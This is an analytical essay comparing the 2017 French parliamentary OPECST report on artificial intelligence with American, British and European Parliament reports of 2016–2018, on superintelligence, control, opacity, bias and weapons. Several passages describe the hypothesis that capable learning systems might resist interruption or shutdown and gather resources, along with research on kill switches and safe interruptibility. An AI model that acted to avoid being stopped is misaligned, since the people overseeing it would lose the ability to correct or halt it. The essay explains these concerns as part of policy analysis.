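# The 2017 de Ganay–Gillot report on artificial intelligence compared with American, British and European reports of 2016–2018

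## The reports, their authors and their powers

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating a text. On 14 March 2017 OPECST, the French parliament's joint office for assessing scientific and technological choices, adopted a report on AI. Its rapporteurs, who ran the inquiry and wrote the text, were the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot. *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* calls for AI that is controlled, useful and "demystified", by which they meant that the public should lose fears the rapporteurs considered groundless.

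The French report came in the middle of a series of similar documents. The Obama White House had published three between October and December 2016, and a House of Commons committee had published one in October 2016. The European Parliament passed a resolution on robots in February 2017, and a House of Lords committee published its report in April 2018. These texts share many concerns, but their authors had very different amounts of time, evidence and authority, and only some could expect a reply.

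Two events explain much of the reports' timing. In January 2015 some 700 researchers and entrepreneurs signed an open letter on the potential dangers of AI, and within a year it had more than 5,000 signatures. *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, de Ganay and Gillot's official English synopsis, cites the letter as "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". The rapporteurs date the public debate from this letter, though they thought no serious argument supported its warning. Then in March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. Go has simple rules but offers more choices at each move than chess, and some observers had thought such a win impossible.

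AlphaGo could only play Go. Specialists call such a system narrow. General AI, which the French authors call "strong AI", would match humans across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far outperform them. Neither existed when these committees sat.

### London, Washington and Strasbourg

Two of the reports came out on 12 October 2016. One was the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The committee chose the subject itself because ministers, when asked, could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind their policy on AI. The inquiry opened in March 2016. Members read 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind. They also had evidence from institutes that study threats to human survival, among them the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and from Article 36, a group concerned with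 autonomous weapons. The committee meant to look at robotics and AI "in the round", and the report's chapters range from jobs through ethics and law to research funding, but none is on medicine or defence.

A Commons committee's recommendations do not bind the government. By convention it replies, normally within two months. This time it took three months, and the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page dates the response to 16 January 2017.

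*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) came from the US executive branch rather than a parliament. It was produced by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across that branch. The subcommittee that drafted it was formed only in May 2016, and its members came from departments and agencies including the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. White House staff organised five public workshops and received 161 responses to a written request for information. As the subcommittee's membership would suggest, the report covers weapons and cybersecurity. A companion plan set out priorities for federally funded research, and the Council left a fuller treatment of jobs and the economy to a later volume.

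That volume, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), followed on 20 December. Staff from the president's economic, domestic policy, budget and science offices reviewed research on past and present automation. They proposed three strategies: invest in AI, educate and train people for future jobs, and support workers through the change. The writers were advising their own government, so there was little reason for a formal reply. But they had little time, because the administration left office a month later. The report already described the economic effects of automation as a challenge for "the next Administration and its successors".

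The European text has the most legal weight of these reports. Mady Delvaux, who chaired a working group on robotics in the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, published a first draft on 31 May 2016. Six other committees gave opinions, and the Parliament's technology assessment panel commissioned an ethics study. Members tabled more than 500 amendments and, according to de Ganay and Gillot, rejected proposals for a robot tax and a universal income. The Parliament adopted the final text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February 2017. It covers only civil uses and takes legal liability for damage as its starting point.

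The Delvaux resolution is a formal request for legislation. The European Parliament cannot normally propose laws itself; only the European Commission, the Union's executive, can do so. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Parliament ask the Commission for a proposal, and here it asked for a directive. If the Commission refuses, it must give its reasons. No other document in the group imposed a similar legal duty on the body it addressed.

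### The French inquiry

The Senate's economic affairs committee referred the subject to OPECST on 29 February 2016, shortly before AlphaGo's match. The office named its rapporteurs on 18 May, and they presented a feasibility study on 28 June. Parliamentary work stopped at the end of February 2017 ahead of the presidential and legislative elections, which left a little more than six months. De Ganay and Gillot acknowledge that this was very short for such a subject and call the result exploratory.

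De Ganay and Gillot gathered evidence through interviews and travel. In September 2016 they went to Geneva and to a seminar on the ethics of AI at Arcachon, and in December they went to Britain. A day of public hearings at the Senate on 19 January 2017 drew more than 97,000 live viewers on Facebook, a record audience for the Senate. Their trip to the United States began on 22 January, two days after the Obama administration, whose reports they were studying, left office. They went to Brussels in February.

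Because time was short, the rapporteurs also had to limit their scope. They listed nine possible areas and gave priority to five: public research, private research, philosophy and ethics, politics and law, and education. Economics and industry were secondary. Transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings by technology, was covered only in part, as an ethical question. The rapporteurs set aside medical uses, which they thought deserved a separate report, and mention them mostly as illustrations. They left out defence because military AI is largely a matter for international rules and because secrecy would have made the facts extremely hard to get. The French report therefore has little on weapons because the rapporteurs did not study them, not because they found the risk to be small.

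OPECST adopted the report unanimously. The text evidently changed after the vote, since the printed version has a registration date of 15 March but describes a government AI plan that ministers announced on 21 March.

Its 15 proposals fall under the three words of the title:

- **Controlled** (proposals 1–5): avoid heavy legal constraints on research, and prefer European or international rules to national ones; favour safe, transparent and fair algorithms and draw up a charter; teach ethics in specialised degrees; have a national ethics institute lead the public debate; support retraining as jobs change.
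- **Useful** (6–11): restore the place of basic and public research; build European champions while still supporting small firms; steer research money towards social benefit; expand university courses and create at least one centre of excellence in France; organise national research competitions; bring more women and more diversity into the field.
- **Demystified** (12–15): teach computing, with some AI, in schools; run public information campaigns; explain the practical consequences of AI and robots; watch for sensational and alarmist uses of the idea.

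The proposals in the de Ganay–Gillot report were not binding, and the government did not have to respond to them formally. OPECST's role is to brief the legislature on technical questions before it has to decide them.

### The Lords a year later

In the summer of 2017 the House of Lords set up a thirteen-member Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with a remit dated 29 June, to study the economic, ethical and social implications of progress in AI. Its report, *AI in the UK*, appeared on 16 April 2018 and draws on 223 written submissions and 57 witnesses over 22 sessions, far more evidence than the Commons inquiry had. Members also visited DeepMind, Cambridge and the BBC, and took a lesson in programming a neural network, the kind of layered learning system behind most recent progress. The report limits "artificial intelligence" to narrow systems unless otherwise stated, but it has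 a chapter on healthcare and a section on autonomous weapons, both subjects that the French rapporteurs had set aside.

The UK government responded to the Lords Select Committee's report within about ten weeks. The UK Parliament's notice of 28 June, *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), announced the response and an upcoming debate in the House.

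The opening chapter of the report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence lists five recent documents that the committee "sought to build upon". All are British: the Commons report, a Royal Society study of machine learning, a joint study of data governance by the British Academy and the Royal Society, a review of the AI industry and a government White Paper. The de Ganay–Gillot report is not on the list, though a later chapter may cite it. The White House reports and the Delvaux resolution are also missing, so the committee does not appear to have singled out the French report.

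### How the French report described its predecessors

The French rapporteurs paid more attention to work abroad, giving eight pages to the American, British and European texts and a further section to China and Japan. Most of their summary is sound, but some of it is wrong or incomplete in ways that matter to anyone using it to compare the texts.

De Ganay and Gillot correctly describe the legal status of the Delvaux resolution, including the Commission's duty to explain a refusal. They also correctly report that MEPs wanted the Commission to consider legal personality for robots as a long-term option, an idea they themselves rejected. They are less exact on insurance, describing the compulsory insurance scheme and the guarantee fund as being for victims of accidents with self-driving cars. The Parliament intended both for specific categories of robots, not only cars, and cited existing car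 insurance as the model.

De Ganay and Gillot also criticise the resolution for failing to separate physical robots from virtual ones. This is only partly fair, because although the preamble groups "robots, bots, androids" together, the European Parliament's list of "smart robot" characteristics for the Commission to use in a definition included "at least a minor physical support". The French summary omits the recital in which members accepted that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

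Accounts of the vote differ. The French report gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions, while some accounts give 396, 123 and 85. *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in the European Parliament's own legislative file, supports the French figures, so they are better attested, although only the roll-call list could settle the matter. The difference has no legal effect, because Article 225 requires a majority of all members, which meant 376 votes in a chamber of 751, and both counts exceed that.

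In its pages on the United States, the de Ganay–Gillot report announces three reports but summarises only two. It gives little more than the title and subject of the December study of automation, and omits the study's three strategies. It also omits the first report's section on weapons, which fits the rapporteurs' decision to leave out defence. The rapporteurs count five public workshops in the text but four in a footnote; the American authors counted five.

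The National Science and Technology Council wrote in October 2016 that machines were "very unlikely" to show broad intelligence at or above the human level within 20 years. The French summary weakens this to "peu probable" (unlikely), a difference that bears on the later argument about superintelligence. The French wording is closer to the White House's position in December, when the Executive Office of the President repeated the council's sentence almost word for word but dropped the "very".

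The rapporteurs also made the American position on regulation sound firmer than it was. They wrote that the White House found existing regulation sufficient for the time being. In its executive summary, the Council wrote only that where a risk already falls under existing rules, officials should first ask whether those rules deal with it adequately or need adapting.

The French account of the Commons report conveys the committee's main complaint, that the government had failed to lead. It says much less about the specific dangers the committee named, including accidental bias, decisions that nobody can explain, and the difficulty of verifying that a system works as intended. The French report's second proposal, for safe, transparent and fair algorithms, addresses much the same worries, but its readers could easily miss that the Commons committee had raised them earlier.

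The most serious doubt is whether Britain's commission on artificial intelligence was ever created. The Commons committee had recommended a "standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence", based at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science. De Ganay and Gillot call it a "national" commission, which is a small slip. They then write that the government announced the commission's creation at the Institute in its response of January 2017. But on the same page they say that the response contained no new decisions, and setting up a national commission would surely have been one.

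Other evidence counts against the announcement. On 17 January 2017, the day after the response came out, the Royal Society (2017) published comments by the two co-chairs of its data governance project with the British Academy. They welcomed a "signal" that the government would draw on expertise in finding the right principles and regulation, but did not mention a commission, an odd omission if the response had announced one. Fifteen months later, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence still described the commission as something the Commons had recommended and gave no indication that anyone had set it up.

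If this is an error, de Ganay and Gillot may have mistaken a proposal for a settled plan. According to Tech Monitor, the Turing Institute wrote to the Commons committee on 21 October 2016, offering to lead the commission "should this recommendation be taken forward". Tech Monitor presented this conditional offer to a parliamentary committee as the Institute "agreeing to work with the UK government". De Ganay and Gillot visited both the Commons and the Institute in mid-December, before the government had replied. The evidence is indirect, but the government probably announced no such commission in January 2017.

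## Superintelligence and public alarm

"Superintelligence" raises four separate questions: whether such a system is possible, when it might arrive, whether it would be dangerous, and whether governments should act on it now. The French report is the bluntest of those compared here. In its English synopsis, de Ganay and Gillot call an imminent superintelligence "just a fantasy", but that phrase concerns only timing. On the other three questions, their position is less settled, and closer to that of the American and British reports, than the phrase suggests.

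### Whether it is possible

The argument about strong AI takes up about seven pages of the full French text, published by the Assemblée nationale. The rapporteurs grant that it makes no sense to deny that strong AI is possible, but much of what follows reads like a case that it is impossible.

De Ganay and Gillot write that human intelligence cannot be reduced to calculation, and that people who fear strong AI forget emotion and the intelligence of the body. They sympathise with critics of computationalism, the view that thinking is rule-governed information processing, and especially with the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese sentences. The answers convince a Chinese speaker outside that the person knows the language, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that a program can at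 best simulate a mind.

Even if Searle is right that the person in the Chinese room understands nothing, the speaker outside still gets good answers. The thought experiment limits only what a machine can understand, and policy depends mostly on what it can do. Searle used "strong AI" to mean a machine with a real mind, while most of the debate about risk concerns performance. The rapporteurs switch between the two senses without saying so, so they seem both to accept strong AI and to rule it out.

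The rapporteurs' use of "singularity" causes a similar problem. They define it as the step from weak (narrow) AI to strong AI. Yet in a footnote they quote the mathematician Irving John Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The step that worried Good comes after machines reach the human level, and the rapporteurs never ask how quickly it might happen.

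The report's better sceptical argument is empirical. Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, told de Ganay and Gillot that impressive results were still limited to restricted settings, and that robots did not understand their surroundings or the effects of their own actions. AlphaGo might be the best Go player ever, but it could not talk or tell a cat from a dog. In early 2017 this was good evidence that no existing system was close to general intelligence, but much weaker evidence about how long that would remain true.

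None of the other committees ruled out general AI. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recorded a continuing debate about whether it was possible and when it might come, and took no side. The Lords committee saw far more progress in narrow systems than in general ones.

### When it might come

The de Ganay–Gillot report starts from the premise that nobody can scientifically demonstrate a date for superintelligence, a view shared by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. It adds that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has limits, and that the field has a long record of failed promises. It mainly criticises Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who worked at Google, but it is careless with his forecast. The main text says he expects machines to rival human intelligence by 2020, while a footnote says he expects only that computers will match the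 brain's processing capacity by then. The footnote is closer to the truth, since Kurzweil's date for human-level intelligence was 2029.

If nobody can show when strong AI will arrive, nobody can show that it is far away either. The rapporteurs could reply that a person can be very unsure when something will happen and still think it unlikely in the next ten years, and that those who announce that it is imminent carry the burden of proof. That seems right to a point, but the reply only works with a specific number of years, and the rapporteurs never say how many they mean by "short term" or "medium term".

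Five months before the French report, the National Science and Technology Council in Washington judged human-level general intelligence very unlikely within 20 years. It also reported a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and agreed with them. Events could contradict this judgement, which makes it much easier to test than the French report's.

To support the view that catastrophe was remote, the rapporteurs quote Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who thought that many disaster scenarios came from people unaware of the field's limits. They add similar remarks by managers at IBM and Google, who preferred to speak of "augmented" human intelligence. They give only one sentence to Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, who warned that strong AI might come sooner than expected. Yet they had visited that institute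 and two similar centres at Cambridge, and had met Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The report mentions that these people were worried but gives almost none of their reasons.

The de Ganay–Gillot report also mentions two results, both published by Google in late 2016, that offer some evidence that systems could surprise their designers. In one, two neural networks devised their own encryption without being taught a method. In the other, a translation system appeared to have formed an internal common language. The report draws no conclusion from either result.

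### Whether it would be dangerous

The strongest warning in any of these documents is one that did not survive. Mady Delvaux's draft of May 2016 had a recital, one of the numbered statements of fact or opinion that come before the requests in a resolution, on AI surpassing human intellect. Set beside the later versions, recital I of the European Parliament draft loses its date and everything it said about danger:

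| | Draft, May 2016 | Committee text, January 2017, and adopted resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | "within the space of a few decades" | "in the long-term" |
| Event | AI "could surpass human intellectual capacity" | Same words |
| Control | Without preparation, a possible challenge to "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" | No mention |
| Survival | Perhaps also a challenge to humanity's capacity "to ensure the survival of the species" | No mention |

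Delvaux herself helped to soften it. *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*, a page on Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's work, lists an amendment in her name that replaces the "few decades" with "a long-term perspective". It is less clear whether she also meant to drop the words on survival. Another amendment on Parltrack, dated 26 October 2016, would have kept a warning about control but attached it to "some future point" and asked for close monitoring instead of preparation.

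Members had made the cuts before the final vote. The recital has the same wording in Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the committee text of 27 January, as in the adopted text. Only the recital's letter changed, from Q to P, because the full Parliament removed an earlier recital about taxing robots. The remaining text states a possibility but does not indicate whether it would be good or bad.

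MEPs were still concerned about control. In the body of the resolution, the European Parliament called it essential to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". This replaced a forecast about the human species with a general design requirement that members with very different expectations about AI could agree on.

The French rapporteurs concede in a heading that the singularity may be a risk in the long term, but their reasons for discounting it mostly concern minds and motives. Following the sociologist Dominique Cardon, they argue that believers in strong AI project human reasoning onto machines, and they treat the idea of algorithms becoming conscious as another fantasy. These are fair replies to the *Terminator* films, but they do not address the argument that a system could do great harm simply by pursuing a badly chosen goal very competently.

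The rapporteurs knew of a version of that argument. A few pages earlier, they describe work by three French researchers, Thierry Berthier, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Olivier Kempf, on how AI could set off a military crisis. In the researchers' scenario, the systems neither intend harm nor understand what they are doing. Each component is safe alone, and the danger comes from how human choices and automatic processes combine. If existing kinds of AI can be dangerous without consciousness, a more capable system could be too.

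### Whether it should affect policy now

The US National Science and Technology Council made the best argument for leaving superintelligence mostly out of current policy. It held that the government should adopt nearly the same near-term policies whether or not long-term fears about superintelligence were justified. The government should address the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and fund research on more advanced systems and how to manage them. The Council also wanted officials to watch for milestones that would show general AI was getting closer.

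The main question is whether the two sets of policies are nearly the same. In 2016 they probably were, since nobody knew how to build the systems in question and safety research was useful in either case. They would differ if the long-term risk required a burdensome measure, such as delaying or licensing the training of a system before it had harmed anyone. A government that did not expect the risk would have little reason to adopt such a measure.

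The European Parliament took a similar position but explained it less. It asked the Commission and member states to encourage research into the possible long-term effects of these technologies, including their dangers, and to promptly start a public debate about their consequences.

The British House of Commons committee did not give general AI its own heading or mention it in the summary, although the Future of Humanity Institute and Huw Price, who led the Cambridge centres, had given evidence. It did quote a warning from Stephen Hawking, Russell and two other scientists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever", but neither endorsed nor rebutted it.

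The French rapporteurs made 15 proposals, none of them for research on superintelligence. They did want more work on loss of control, and they asked OPECST to keep following the subject in 2017 and 2018.

When OPECST met on 14 March 2017, Gillot went further than the printed text. The senator told colleagues that the alarmist visions making AI hard to accept were mistaken and spread by "ignorants" (ignorant people). According to the minutes published by the Assemblée nationale, no member questioned this claim or the verdict on superintelligence. They discussed robot taxes, women in science, Chinese competition and public investment.

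The chairman, Jean-Yves Le Déaut, came closest to starting a debate when he suggested an international agreement like the Oviedo Convention, which restricts changes to the human genome. He also insisted that every robot and machine using AI must stay under human control. Gillot answered that this was the emergency stop, which the second proposal already covered. Le Déaut asked the rapporteurs to repeat the point in their conclusion and Gillot agreed, but the printed conclusion does not contain it.

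### The letter of January 2015

De Ganay and Gillot blamed much of the public's anxiety on the open letter of January 2015, which they said no serious argument supported. In French they describe the letter as a warning about "dérive malveillante" (roughly, malicious drift), while in English they describe it as a warning about the "malicious misuse and dangers of AI" and add that it had no scientific basis.

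The letter fits neither description. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation near Boston founded in March 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others. In a few paragraphs, the signatories described recent progress and asked for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. They did not predict hostile machines or human extinction. Some 160 pages after dismissing the letter, the rapporteurs quote its central sentence, in which the signatories call it important to study how society could enjoy the benefits of AI and avoid the pitfalls.

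The letter's arguments were in a research agenda published with it, which Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote. A good part of the agenda concerns ordinary problems, such as jobs, privacy and liability for self-driving cars. Its technical part has four headings:

- **Verification:** did the builders make the system to its specification?
- **Validity:** could a system that meets its specification still behave badly?
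- **Security:** can outsiders manipulate it?
- **Control:** can people correct it once it is running?

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cited existing arguments that a very capable future machine might become hard to control whatever its task. Even without malice, such a machine would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it complete the task.

This was speculative in 2015, and a sceptic could reasonably say that no real system behaved that way. The agenda neither claimed nor showed that the danger was close. But the rapporteurs' charge of "no serious argument" is wrong. Their own proposal for an emergency stop rests partly on work at Google about learning systems that might learn to prevent people from interrupting them, which is the agenda's control problem. Armstrong, whose warning they had given only a sentence, co-wrote that work.

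De Ganay and Gillot were also unfair to a second letter, of July 2015, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons. They wrote that its signatories argued AI could become more dangerous than nuclear warheads. The signatories had described autonomous weapons as a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms.

The dismissal reflected the rapporteurs' suspicion that the large American companies and Elon Musk, who funded many of the new ethics initiatives, might be creating a smokescreen to avoid questions about personal data and privacy. They reached no conclusion and gave the funders the benefit of the doubt. The worry was legitimate, since attention to distant risks can distract from present ones. But the rapporteurs did not apply the same suspicion to employees of those companies, who supplied much of the testimony that the distant risks were nothing to fear.

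The rapporteurs reproduced the 23 principles adopted in January 2017 at a Future of Life Institute conference in Asilomar, California. The signatories included 846 AI and robotics researchers. One principle is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because there is no consensus. Another is to place strict safety controls on systems that can improve or copy themselves. The rapporteurs' only direct response is that such initiatives give too much attention to the risk of a strong AI that dominates or extinguishes humanity.

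### Public fear as a policy problem

De Ganay and Gillot wanted the state to address public fear of AI because that fear could slow down a useful technology. They thought catastrophic images in films and the press made it hard for society to accept AI, and that a frightened legislature might use the precautionary principle to restrict research in advance, leaving France behind other countries. The reasoning is coherent, but it depends on how frightened the public was and why, and their two pages on public awareness cite no opinion survey.

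Proposal 13 calls for information campaigns, educational television and an international AI and robotics fair in France. The rapporteurs wanted the public to learn that progress in AI is above all beneficial, that people can control its risks, and that strong AI "reste peu probable" (remains unlikely). They put no time limit on this last claim, although they had written in their analysis that strong AI was possible and its date unknowable. The campaign would therefore have sounded more certain than the evidence behind it. The rapporteurs also wanted the large technology companies to help teach the public and share the cost, despite having doubts about those companies' motives.

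Proposal 15, on sensational and alarmist uses of AI, is milder than it sounds. The rapporteurs wanted to respect freedom of expression and artistic freedom. They suggested checks on advertising by the industry's self-regulatory body, a non-binding professional charter, and work with journalism schools on balanced coverage. The proposal was partly aimed at hype, since companies were tempted to label anything they sold "AI". However, the rapporteurs left open the possibility of borrowing from existing legislation.

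A year later, many researchers made the same complaint to the Lords committee, saying that Hollywood and inaccurate reporting had given the public an unduly negative view of AI. The committee agreed that coverage was sometimes sensationalist, but concluded that the government should not intervene in how the media report on AI or try to promote an entirely positive view of it. Instead, the government should build public confidence and explain the risks. This is the safer approach, because a government that has told people not to worry will find it harder to persuade them of a danger if the evidence changes.

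### How the judgements have aged

The sceptics of 2017 were right about the next few years, as no superintelligence appeared in the five years after OPECST's vote. The writer Vernor Vinge, whom the rapporteurs cite as an early prophet of the singularity, predicted in 1993 that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but 2023 passed without it. Much of what happened also matched LeCun's picture of machines becoming steadily more capable and easier to use, with no sudden break.

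The rapporteurs' supporting examples are now out of date. One general-purpose model can now hold a conversation, describe a photograph and write software, so the example of a Go program that could not recognise a cat is no longer persuasive. The rapporteurs were also reassured by their belief that a human and a machine together could still beat any machine alone at chess. Chess engines have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. These changes remove the main empirical reason the rapporteurs gave for thinking superintelligence remote, though they do not prove that it is near.

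No one can now attribute the warnings to ignorance. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign, and specialists do disagree. The British government held a summit at Bletchley Park that November, where France, Britain, the United States and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberately or not. The declaration specifically mentioned problems of control.

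Forecast dates have become earlier but still vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Such answers shift with the wording of the question, and knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting it. Still, a one-in-ten chance within four years is hard to reconcile with "pure fantasy". The American judgement of 2016 covers the 20 years to 2036, so it remains unsettled.

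## Present-day risks and proposed safeguards

De Ganay and Gillot argued against fears that came from films because they worried that people would mistake real problems for science fiction and ignore them. They asked readers to separate *Terminator* from problems that might actually arise, sooner or later. These included cars that hackers could take over, algorithms that nobody could explain, and data that carried old discrimination into new decisions. The American, British and European reports discuss many of the same risks but propose very different responsibilities for the people who build and sell these systems.

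### Loss of control

The most concrete demand in French proposal 2 is that people must be able to interrupt any AI system or robot with an emergency stop, which could be a physical button or a software command. The reasons are mostly ordinary. For example, the roboticist Raja Chatila reminded the rapporteurs that any robot can be dangerous, because it is a powerful moving object and its power supply can electrocute someone.

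An emergency stop was hardly new for factory robots, since EU law already required one on most machinery. Extending the idea to software is harder. De Ganay and Gillot warned that stopping a system abruptly can have serious and unpredictable effects, so an operator may have to choose quickly between the harm from a malfunction and the harm from the stop. Chatila gave the example of AI that manages a large city's electricity supply, where switching off the system could also cut the city's power. He thought it was already too late by the time anyone needed the red button, and wanted constant monitoring to catch problems early. The proposal does not specify who should be able to stop a system, how fast it must halt, or what condition it should be in afterwards.

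Learning systems may also learn to avoid being stopped, because each interruption reduces the reward they earn for finishing a task. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee noted that DeepMind and Oxford researchers were working on a "kill switch" that a system would not learn to evade. Their 2016 paper showed that some standard learning methods already had this property and that others needed only a small change. CERNA, a French committee on the ethics of digital research, asked whether a robot should ever be able to stop its user from switching it off. De Ganay and Gillot left that question to further research.

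Requiring emergency stops is consistent with calling the fear of an imminent superintelligence a fantasy, since a factory press needs a stop button although nobody thinks it is intelligent. But the rapporteurs separated film-inspired fears from real problems by where a fear comes from, not by what a machine can do. This distinction is little help with hard cases such as resistance to interruption, which is a concern in very simple programs as well as in much more capable ones. The rapporteurs blurred the line themselves when they ended their discussion of the red button by adapting Raymond Aron's Cold War formula, "peace impossible, war improbable", to say that since peace with the machines was improbable, the task was to make war impossible.

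A model "licence" for designers, annexed to the European Parliament's Delvaux resolution, also calls for kill switches, but they need only be "consistent with reasonable design objectives". An accompanying voluntary code of conduct for engineers adds that a robot should have a reversibility model of which actions it can undo and how, so that its user can return to the last good stage of the work. This is more specific than the French proposal, although some events, such as collisions, cannot be undone.

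In Washington, the main response was research. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) gives four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe:

- Their surroundings can be too complex to test exhaustively.
- They may go on learning after release and behave in new ways.
- Programmers may fail to translate what they want into the goal they give the machine.
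- The people who use a system respond to it differently, which can affect its safety.

Experts had told the Commons committee much the same about systems that keep learning after release. Traditional software testing assumes that the program in use is the one engineers tested, which is not true of these systems.

The Council included long-term safety in the same strategy. It wanted research on software that might one day rewrite and improve itself, including ways to confine such a system during testing, check that it still follows its designers' original goals, and let it infer what its users value. The plan also quotes the January 2015 open letter that de Ganay and Gillot dismissed. It places no duty on companies and leaves the details to a later implementation framework.

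### Opaque algorithms

According to de Ganay and Gillot, nobody had a satisfactory theory of why deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, worked so well. They wanted systems to keep activity logs, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could trace a malfunction back to the last decisions and the reasons for them. Such logs would help to establish what a deep network did and when, but often not why, because they consist largely of inputs, outputs and long lists of numbers. The rapporteurs acknowledged that transparency in deep learning did not yet exist and made it a research priority. They wanted more laboratories to join TransAlgo, a platform for evaluating algorithms that the French computing institute Inria launched in 2017.

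De Ganay and Gillot also proposed that the state should not pick technologies, but should give priority to the transparent one where two perform equally well. This rule will often not apply. The National Science and Technology Council observed that decision trees, which reach a result through a visible series of simple questions, are easy to interpret but generally less accurate. In such cases, a buyer following the French rule could still choose the opaque system.

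The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if those systems were less powerful and accurate. It also thought it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks. This requirement is the strictest of the practical proposals, and its drawback is that a hospital might have to wait for a tool that already diagnosed patients better than its doctors.

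The European Parliament set the strictest standard, saying that it should always be possible to give the reasons for an AI-assisted decision that substantially affects people's lives, and to reduce the system's computations to a form that humans can understand. It also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records every transaction and the logic behind it, and accident investigators to have access to the source code and input data. The Parliament did not explain what should happen when a system cannot meet the standard, whereas de Ganay and Gillot acknowledged that their own goals might be unattainable.

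The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee used a move by AlphaGo to illustrate how hard AI decisions can be to explain. The move was so unusual that commentators thought the program had malfunctioned. The committee expected the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to create a "right to explanation" for automated decisions, and proposed no technical standard of its own. Lawyers argued for years about whether the regulation had created such a right. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

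### Biased data

De Ganay and Gillot called bias one of the biggest problems in machine learning and said it lay more in the data than in the algorithms. A system that learns from past decisions will reproduce the discrimination in them, and often nobody notices until researchers look for it. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee cited the well-known case of Google's photo app, which had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Researchers told the committee that any data-driven system can be biased by the choice of training data, so a system that learns mostly from white faces will be worse at recognising others.

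The French diagnosis is useful, but it leaves out developers' choice of what a system should predict. A poor choice can lead to discrimination even when the data are accurate. For example, police software that uses past arrests as a stand-in for crime will send officers back to the districts they already patrol most.

The reports proposed few practical remedies. The French rapporteurs asked for vigilance and for algorithms that avoid discrimination, and argued that only basic research could solve the problem. The Commons committee wanted continued monitoring. The American research plan asked scientists to find out how far they could design fairness into a system from the start, and the Executive Office of the President added that a more diverse workforce would help to address bias. The Lords committee came closest to a practical measure by asking for public money to develop tools that test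 whether training data represent the population.

### Machines that pass for people

De Ganay and Gillot wanted their proposed charter to guarantee that citizens always know whether they are dealing with a machine or a human. It would also limit how closely androids and chatbots could imitate living beings. The disclosure rule is the easiest of the French safeguards to apply, because a company knows whether its customer-service agent is a program and can tell people. The rapporteurs did not specify when or how it should do so.

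The European Parliament's licence for designers likewise asked them to make robots identifiable as robots. Parliament was particularly concerned that children, older people and people with disabilities might become emotionally attached to a machine. But it described smart robots as having at least some physical body, so the French wording fits chatbots better. The Commons committee's chapter on ethics does not mention the issue. The Lords committee addressed a related issue by asking industry to set up voluntary ways of telling consumers when AI makes significant or sensitive decisions about them. Neither safeguard replaces the other, because AI can make decisions about people who never talk to it and can talk to people without deciding anything.

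### Autonomous weapons

De Ganay and Gillot wrote that the French charter could also propose a ban on killer robots, but added that the debate belonged in international arms conventions and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Having left defence out of their inquiry, they did not define a killer robot or say how much human control would be enough.

Richard Moyes of Article 36 proposed a more precise standard to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, under which a human would specify the target of every attack. The British government had told a United Nations meeting in November 2015 that it saw no clear value in new rules, and it maintained that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 asked what form that control would take. The committee recorded the disagreement but made no recommendation on weapons.

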